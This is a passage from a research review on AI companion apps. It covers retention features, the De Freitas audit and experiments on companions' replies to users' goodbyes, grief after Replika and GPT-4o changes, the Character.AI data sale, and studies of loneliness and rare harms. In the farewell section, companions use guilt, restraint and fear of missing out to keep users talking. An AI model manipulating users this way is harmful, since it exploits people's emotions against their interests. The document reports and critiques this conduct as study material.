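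De Freitas makes two predictions about caregiving. If researchers make people more attached to a companion, for example through repeated conversations, its displays of distress should be more likely to keep them from leaving. If companions do displace human contact, users' guilt and sense of responsibility should help explain this, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek. If guilt made no difference, the caregiving account would be much weaker.

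To test for addiction, researchers would have to let people use an AI companion as much as they liked, find those who wanted to cut down, and follow their attempts for months. Clinicians who didn't know how much each person used the app could judge whether it had damaged that person's sleep, work or relationships. If most people cut down without much trouble, "addiction" would be the wrong word for all but a few of them.

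## How companion products hold users, and what happens when they change or close

If a companion's displays of distress keep people from leaving, as De Freitas predicts, companies have a financial reason to allow them. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people talk for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, add that people use these apps in long sessions but many leave over time.

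### Features that may keep people talking

A *persona* is the character a chatbot plays, such as a shy classmate or a vampire. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million of them, so someone who tires of one character can try another instead of deleting the app. The month-long UK trial can't show whether a friendlier persona makes people talk for longer, because the researchers set how often they talked.

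Memory makes a companion harder to replace, because a new one wouldn't know what the user had told the old one. The UK trial found that memory had no effect on how much people liked the chatbot, though four weeks may be too short to build a history worth keeping. Users of the app Chai do seem to value their chat history. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Chai experimentally hid all but the last 14 days of chat, users objected, saying they liked to revisit and resume old conversations.

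Some companions send unprompted messages, such as "I was just thinking about you". These may bring people back to an app that shows advertisements, but the evidence comes mostly from notifications in other apps. Companies earn money more directly when people subscribe for romantic or sexual conversation. These subscriptions show that people want such conversation, but not that it makes them talk for longer.

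In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suspect that people also stay because these relationships lack natural endings, such as a friend moving away. Users can also feel protective of their companions. One Replika user worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. Knox and colleagues offer these ideas as hypotheses to test, and drew some of them from science fiction.

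Companies present the same features as the reason to have a companion, and many users agree. Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares". In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, users valued Replika's constant availability and lack of judgement, and commonly reported less anxiety. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* quotes a reviewer who had "never felt less lonely".

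The best evidence that any feature prolongs use concerns emotional appeals at the moment someone tries to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a clear signal that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, the well-being app. The share passed 50% in very long conversations.

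To see how apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
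| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. With all six apps, the average is 31%.

The manipulative replies used six tactics:

- **Leaving too soon** (34%), as in "You're leaving already?"
- **Emotional neglect** (21%), which implies that leaving will hurt the companion.
- **Pressure to respond** (20%), usually through questions.
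- **Fear of missing out** (16%), such as an offer to show the user a selfie.
- **Restraint** (13%), in which the companion describes, for example, grabbing the user's arm.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%).

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

"Manipulative" is a harsh word for the most common tactic, since many friends say "You're leaving already?" The audit also can't show that companies designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written to be possessive might well grab someone's arm. An LLM trained on romantic fiction could write such a line without anyone at the company asking for it. But Flourish's score shows that an app can avoid these replies, and a company that profits from them has little reason to remove them.

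### Whether the tactics work, and what they cost

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who each talked to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes before sending it a goodbye message. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of the tactics, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

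| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Likelihood of quitting the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who got this reply stayed 82 seconds longer and sent about three more messages than those who got a plain goodbye. They sent about 16 times as many messages, a large multiple because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye.

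People spent much of the extra conversation trying to leave. In 75% of the 250 continued chats the researchers read, the person said again that they were going. Many stayed polite even when Jessie's replies were not, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the "one more thing" reply with a plain goodbye. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not make people expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a strong bond.

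Comparing these replies with a plain goodbye probably makes the tactics look more effective than they are. "I want to say one more thing" leaves a conversation unfinished, and most people would wait to hear the rest, whereas "Goodbye and take care" closes it. A friendly question about the user's plans for the evening might have held them almost as long. The experiments show that these replies delay people, but not how much of the delay comes from emotional pressure.

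The results also offer little support for the idea that guilt keeps people from leaving. "I exist solely for you" was one of the least effective replies, and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. But participants had talked with Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas's prediction is about users who have become attached.

People who read the needy and controlling replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. After the restraint reply, people rated how much the company deserved to be sued at 37 out of 100, compared with 17 after a neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply did the company no measurable harm, even though people recognised it as manipulative, so a company that cared only about usage and reputation would choose that one.

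Each participant had a single chat or read a single exchange, so the experiments can't show whether these tactics increase use over months. Someone who hears "one more thing" every night may stop finding it intriguing.

### When a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Boles reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and that some took it as a romantic rejection. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the removal as temporary but says users found their companions unrecognisable.

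De Freitas and another team studied this update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They classified the tone and main emotion of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, and looked for expressions of loss and mentions of mental health. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

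These figures count posts rather than users. Satisfied users have little reason to post after an update, while an upset user may post ten times, so the share of negative posts can triple even if most users hardly notice the change. De Freitas also acknowledges that the posts can't serve as clinical assessments and that Reddit attracts unusually heavy users.

In a survey from the same research, Replika users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This fits the idea that people grieve because they have lost someone in particular, though people who are already grieving may also see a bigger change.

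Do and colleagues studied 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026, from model updates to complete shutdowns. For 19 of the disruptions, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, adjusting for trends on three unrelated forums. Language associated with anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after a disruption. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, such as romantic conversation or access to a particular model.

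The average increase in distress is weaker evidence than it looks, and the differences between kinds of disruption are more informative. Except for shutdowns and other complete losses of access, the researchers included a change only if a backlash to it was already documented, which makes a rise in distress almost certain. Their software also classified posts by words and short phrases, so it could count "they killed her", written about a chatbot, as a sign of suicidal thinking.

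Half of the 30 disruptions happened at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons, as Replika's did. A change meant to protect children can therefore distress adults, and sometimes the children too. Companies did not give adequate notice in 20 cases, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

Advance notice seems to ease the loss of an AI companion, but it doesn't prevent grief. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's sense of loss, particularly if they were more attached. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, yet most of the 58 users in one study still experienced the loss as a complex emotional event, often describing it as a death.

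### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of a general-purpose assistant can react the same way. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after users protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest, which used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student complained to OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many people objected mainly to losing the choice of model. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, although the study can show only that the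 two kinds of complaint occurred together.

The protest continued after the first removal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026 and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so they show that some people grieve for an assistant but can't show how many do.

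OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", a diagnosis the paper disputes in its title. Users who protested saw their grief as evidence that GPT-4o was worth keeping, but someone worried about dependence could see the same grief as evidence that it had to be retired.

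### When a company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, while facing state investigations and lawsuits over harm to children. It planned to sell its app along with its users' accounts and conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that these conversations are very sensitive because people talk to the characters for weeks or months and the company stores every exchange.

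In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The archive also holds IP addresses and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

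The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general warned that under the proposed terms, a buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data.

The company announced the auction result on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. That is less than $2 for each US account. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The attorneys general had complained that the contract named no parent or investors for Smirks and Pangs, which was less than a month old. *Character.AI Sold for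 $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the buyer's owner as Octave Fund I, the venture fund of a New York firm.

The court has so far ruled only on the bidding process and has not yet approved either sale. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule earlier objections from 40 attorneys general, and the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract filed the next day contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had asked for. The hearing on the sales is due on 7 and 8 December.

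The states seem to have won one of their demands. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That may not protect a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, and says user information has to move with the app so that people can keep their characters and chat histories.

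That defence is partly reasonable. Users who want to keep their companion need the new owner to have their conversations, because a companion without them is a poor replacement. But users who confided in a "therapist" character may want those conversations destroyed. A sale could serve both groups if it let each user choose before the data was transferred, but a buyer's promise to maintain high privacy standards doesn't give them that choice.

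Some users try to depend less on one company. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour after an update, or move it to another platform. When Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, turned towards business products, it gave users tools to export their conversations. An export preserves the shared history, but another company's model may still reply in a different voice. Uploading the export also puts a second copy of the user's private conversations on that company's servers.

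## Effects on loneliness and contact with other people

Someone who loses an AI companion may lose something that made them less lonely. In short experiments, people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. But when researchers follow users for months, the people who talk to chatbots most tend to be lonelier, spend less time with other people or report lower well-being.

Both findings can be true, because a chat can cheer someone up for an evening without giving them more contact with other people. Heavy users may also have been lonelier to begin with.

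*Loneliness* is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. Most of the studies measure it with some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has questions about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. A chatbot could easily change how lonely people feel right now without changing how lonely they generally are, and researchers can ask about either.

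### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated how lonely they felt before and after, on a 100-point scale:

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
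| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by 7.1 points among people who talked to another participant, so the researchers describe the chatbot as "on par" with a person. But the other participant was a stranger from the same website, and talking to a friend might have reduced loneliness more.

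The groups were also small, partly because about half of the 601 people recruited failed a comprehension check, though the results held when the researchers included most of them. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the chatbot could have relieved loneliness by up to about 7 points more or less than the human did, a difference as large as the whole effect. The chatbot's lead over YouTube could also be due to chance.

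A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot whose hidden instructions made it a caring companion, a formal assistant, or a tool that handled only grammar, unit conversion and simple sums. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the tool. People in all three groups could have guessed that the researchers hoped for less loneliness and answered accordingly, so this can't easily explain why the companion did best. People felt much more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25) or the tool (12), and the researchers think this is the main reason it helped.

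De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. On average, people were 5.9 points less lonely after a chat than before it. But the relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 without it, and the gap between the groups did not grow.

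The 2024 working paper reported that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2026), instead describes "momentary reductions", which fits the data better.

### Two or three weeks of daily chats

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university with 296 students in their first semester. Each student was given one of three daily tasks. Some texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, others texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

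404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot named Sam. It also fell by about 2% among students who kept a journal, so the small drop in the chatbot group may not have been an effect of the chatbot.

Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students offered much less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because it didn't randomly assign students to give more or less support.

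A simpler explanation is that a classmate can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. Petrova also notes that the partners had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, so the messages weren't the only difference between having a human partner and having Sam. This hardly matters to a student deciding how to spend the evening, since meeting people is one of the advantages of texting them.

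Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or *social health*, a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships.

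With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The month-long UK trial was far larger and also found no effect on psychosocial health, but it compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones.

After one week and after two, people who used Replika were more likely than people who played games to say they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). This is the opposite of what we would expect if Replika satisfied people's need for company. Perhaps talking to it reminded them of what they were missing. But the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week, and the researchers compared several outcomes at several times, so it may be partly due to chance.

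Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike gave more positive answers, with a correlation of 0.71 at the end of the study. But their scores for social health were no better than other participants'. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may believe that it has improved their social life when little has changed.

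### The 981-person trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever they liked).

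On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone used it. The time of year could have affected both.

#### What the researchers randomised

People who used either voice finished less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used it. The differences were tiny. For loneliness, the coefficient was −0.04 with the neutral voice and −0.03 with the engaging one. If these are points on the trial's 1-to-4 loneliness scale, the larger difference is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

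The adjustment for time may even have created these differences. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but people then used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and the neutral voice for 5.6, compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people who spent the same amount of time will make the voice look helpful even if it has no effect.

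People who discussed personal topics finished slightly lonelier (by 0.03) than those who could choose any topic. The same problem could explain this, because people who chose their own topics talked for longer. It doesn't explain as easily why people who discussed personal topics were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06), since keener users should be more dependent.

#### What people chose for themselves

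Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use. They had been assigned a mode and topic, but they controlled how much they used it. Everyone was supposed to talk for five minutes a day, but averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' loneliness at the start, so lonelier people talking more doesn't fully explain the result. But people's lives also change during a month. A woman whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week may become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for longer, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonelier.

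#### Whom people would rather talk to

Shi and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, also report whether participants preferred to confide in a human or an AI at the start and end of the month. Among those who discussed personal topics every day, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics.

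Shi and colleagues don't say whether these changes are percentages or percentage points. If preference for a human had started at 70 out of 100, a fall of 10.3% would take it to about 63, and a fall of 10.3 points to about 60. If everyone had chosen either a human or AI, a fall of 10.3 points for humans would have meant a rise of 10.3 points for AI. The figures must therefore be relative changes, or changes in two separate ratings.

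Either way, this is some of the best evidence that talking to an AI can change whom people want to confide in. The researchers randomly assigned the topics, so only chance could have put people who already preferred AI in the personal group. The result also fits Shi and colleagues' argument that a good experience with AI makes people more likely to choose it next time.

But these are only stated preferences. Someone who says they would rather discuss their marriage with ChatGPT may still discuss it with their family. Fang and colleagues report that personal topics had no overall effect on how much people socialised, but among people who had socialised little to begin with, those with personal topics socialised less.

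### A year of ordinary use

Trials of a few weeks can't show what happens to people who use chatbots for years. Researchers have mostly studied long-term use through surveys of people who choose which chatbots they use and how much.

Surveys taken at a single point in time are the weakest evidence on this question. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed answers from 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. This suggests that a person can feel close to an AI without feeling much less lonely overall, though some may have formed close bonds because they were already lonely.

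Yutong Zhang and colleagues published a survey of Character.AI users in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. In a later paper, the team cites it among the studies that link companion use to outcomes such as loneliness, problematic reliance and less contact with people offline. Because it is a single survey, it also can't show whether any of these came before or after people started using the chatbot.

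#### Two measures of loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026) improved on this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They surveyed them four times about their loneliness and social use of chatbots, and tested whether a change in one predicted a later change in the other.

The results depended on the measure of loneliness. When a single question about emotional isolation was used, people who increased their use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, four months later. People who became more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

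Only one of these links appeared with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not reliably predict feeling less connected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* suggests this is because social connection is a more stable trait, so a habit of chatting to an AI is less likely to change it within months.

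This explanation is reasonable, but researchers could also have come up with it after seeing the results. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is more secure than the finding that chatbots make people lonelier, because the first held with both measures and the second with only one.

#### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and managed to survey 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to tell chatbots personal things. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings of life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

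People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey did not have reliably lower well-being a year later, after the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and their chatbot use at the second survey. But they tended to still be intensive users, and intensive users at the second survey had lower well-being.

The researchers then tested for *social displacement*, in which time or closeness with an AI replaces time or closeness with other people. They multiplied two links together:

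effect through in-person contact = (link from chatbot use to in-person contact) × (link from in-person contact to well-being)

For intensive use, this is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02. Someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they saw less of other people, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The results for companionship and personal disclosure were also about −0.02.

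In-person contact explains roughly a quarter of the link between intensive chatbot use and well-being, if we take both of the study's estimates at face value. This doesn't support the abstract's statement that the links between chatbot use and well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The link that remained after accounting for in-person contact was −0.06, about three times as large as the part explained by that contact. The remaining link was not statistically significant, so it could be zero, but this doesn't show that it is.

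It is also unclear whether chatbot use and reduced in-person contact came before low well-being or after it. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. A man may stay at home and talk to a chatbot because he already feels low. When the researchers estimated people's chatbot use at earlier points in the year, its link with well-being got weaker the further back they went. If harm built up slowly, earlier use should be more clearly linked to well-being than this, although the researchers had to estimate that use by blending the two surveys.

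#### The people who disappeared

Almost two-thirds of the people in the first survey did not answer the second. Most of them had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. But people who used chatbots intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being.

Dropout like this can create a false link between heavy chatbot use and unhappiness. Suppose that a study follows 100 heavy users and 100 light users for a year, and half of each group is happy at the end. Everyone answers the second survey except half of the happy heavy users, who are too busy with new friends. That leaves 25 happy heavy users and 50 unhappy ones, so only 33% of the heavy users seem happy, compared with 50% of the light users, even though the chatbot made no difference to anyone.

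Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, based on their first answers and their record on Prolific. But this correction can't account for things they didn't measure, such as a new relationship that led someone to give up both surveys and chatbots.

The loss of participants also makes simple averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 5.0 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.4 in the second, but the first average includes all 1,182 people, and those with lower well-being were more likely to return. The second average would therefore have been lower even if nobody had become less satisfied.

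### Which causes which

The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness has several possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, time with chatbots may replace time with other people, or both may happen. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use.

Lonely people may be more likely to choose chatbots, but randomised trials can rule this out as an explanation because the researchers decide who uses one. So far, these trials have found little sign that a few minutes of use a day makes people lonelier, though that may be too little to displace time with friends. By comparison, in the first survey of Character.AI users, the typical answer was around half an hour a day, and some people reported more than three hours.

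Even short conversations with AI can displace contact with other people. A man who spends five minutes telling ChatGPT about his divorce may no longer feel the need to call his brother, and that call might have led to dinner and a weekend away. The preference results from the 981-person trial are therefore more relevant here than how long people spent talking. Zhang and colleagues add that the person who isn't called loses out too, and studies that measure only users won't detect this.

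Long-term surveys include heavy users, but they can't fully separate the explanations. Folk and Dunn looked at changes in the same people over time, which makes it less likely that a fixed trait such as shyness explains their results. Events that affect both loneliness and chatbot use could also explain them, which is why Folk warned against calling the pattern a "spiral".

Even if loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, the cycle fades quickly when both effects are small. For example, if feeling one unit lonelier makes someone use a chatbot 0.1 units more, and each unit of use makes them 0.1 units lonelier, the first round adds only 0.01 units of loneliness, and the next adds a hundredth of that. The cycle would become a serious problem only for people in whom both effects are large, and averages across 2,000 adults could easily hide these people.

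Conversation was also declining long before today's chatbots appeared. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. If people now see less of each other, chatbots can't be the original cause, though they could be making it worse.

Some uses of AI may lead to more human contact. In another experiment from Dunn's laboratory, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Using AI to plan what to say to a sister is quite different from using it to complain about her every night, even if each conversation with the AI takes ten minutes.

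On present evidence, lonely people turn to chatbots. It is less certain that chatbots make them lonelier, and any average effect is probably small. Heavy users may plausibly be replacing time with other people, but nobody has yet shown that this explains most of the link between heavy use and loneliness. A better test would take people who already use companion chatbots for an hour or more a day, randomly assign some of them to cut down for several months, and record how much time they spend with other people.

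### Who is most likely to benefit

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief for ordinary adults who feel somewhat lonely and have nobody to talk to at that moment. In the 15-minute experiment, people who did nothing became 4.9 points lonelier, so a chatbot helps most when someone would otherwise sit alone doing nothing. People also tend to underestimate this relief, as participants expected to feel lonelier after talking to the chatbot than they did.

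Replika users often report such benefits too. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, and 89% of these were positive, compared with 64% of the others. But people Replika didn't help may have deleted it without writing a review.

The case for chatbots is weaker for people who could easily talk to someone else. First-year students are surrounded by people who also want to make friends, and a chatbot reduced their loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace meals.

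The Association for Psychological Science notes that nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further. The trial doesn't settle this, because most of the students in it were not very lonely. It is still a guess that chatbots would most help people who lack company, such as a housebound widow whose friends have died, though Dunn suggests they could be valuable for isolated older people.

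Even for the widow, the alternative to a chatbot may be regular phone calls from a person. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell over four weeks. A chatbot is cheaper and available at any hour, but a fair trial would compare it with those phone calls as well as with no intervention.

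## Severe harm and the people most at risk

Trials of chatbots mostly find small average effects, whether beneficial or harmful. These trials provide little evidence about suicide or psychosis, because a harm too rare to show up in a trial can still affect a great many people.

If chatbots seriously harmed 0.1% of their users (a made-up rate for illustration), they would harm a million people among a billion users. A trial of 2,000 users would include two such people on average, and about one such trial in seven would include none. Even if two people in the trial each suffered a collapse in well-being of three standard deviations, the trial's average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations. The month-long UK trial could not have reliably detected a change that small, because it could measure its average effect on emotional health only to within about 0.05 in either direction.

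Researchers could count severe cases instead of averaging scores, but some people become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot. If 0.1% of people would fall seriously ill anyway and chatbots doubled that to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People in crisis may also never sign up, or may drop out, and researchers can't count harm to people who have left. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined the 28-day ChatGPT trial and 981 completed it, though most of the others probably lost interest.

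To find rare harms, researchers have turned to company logs, hospital records and court documents.

### What company records show

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used an LLM to look for emotional signs in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Each *classifier* was a question the LLM answered about a conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

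Emotional use is therefore concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users. But emotional use isn't necessarily harmful, and a widow who talks about her husband would trigger several classifiers. The team also checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples. Over three months, signs of emotional use held steady or declined for most people but increased for a minority. We can't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

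OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show more serious signs in a given week. The newsletter Platformer multiplied the shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
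| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so we can't add them up. For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). At the same rates, the first row would represent about 630,000 people and each of the others about 1.35 million, though the rates may have changed along with the models.

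OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch rare cases. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis. If a classifier catches 24 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, it will flag about 74 people, or 0.07%, and two-thirds of those will be false alarms. It will also miss anyone who keeps their symptoms to themselves. We also can't work out from a weekly figure how many people are affected in a year, because the 1.2 million could be mostly the same people each week or mostly new ones.

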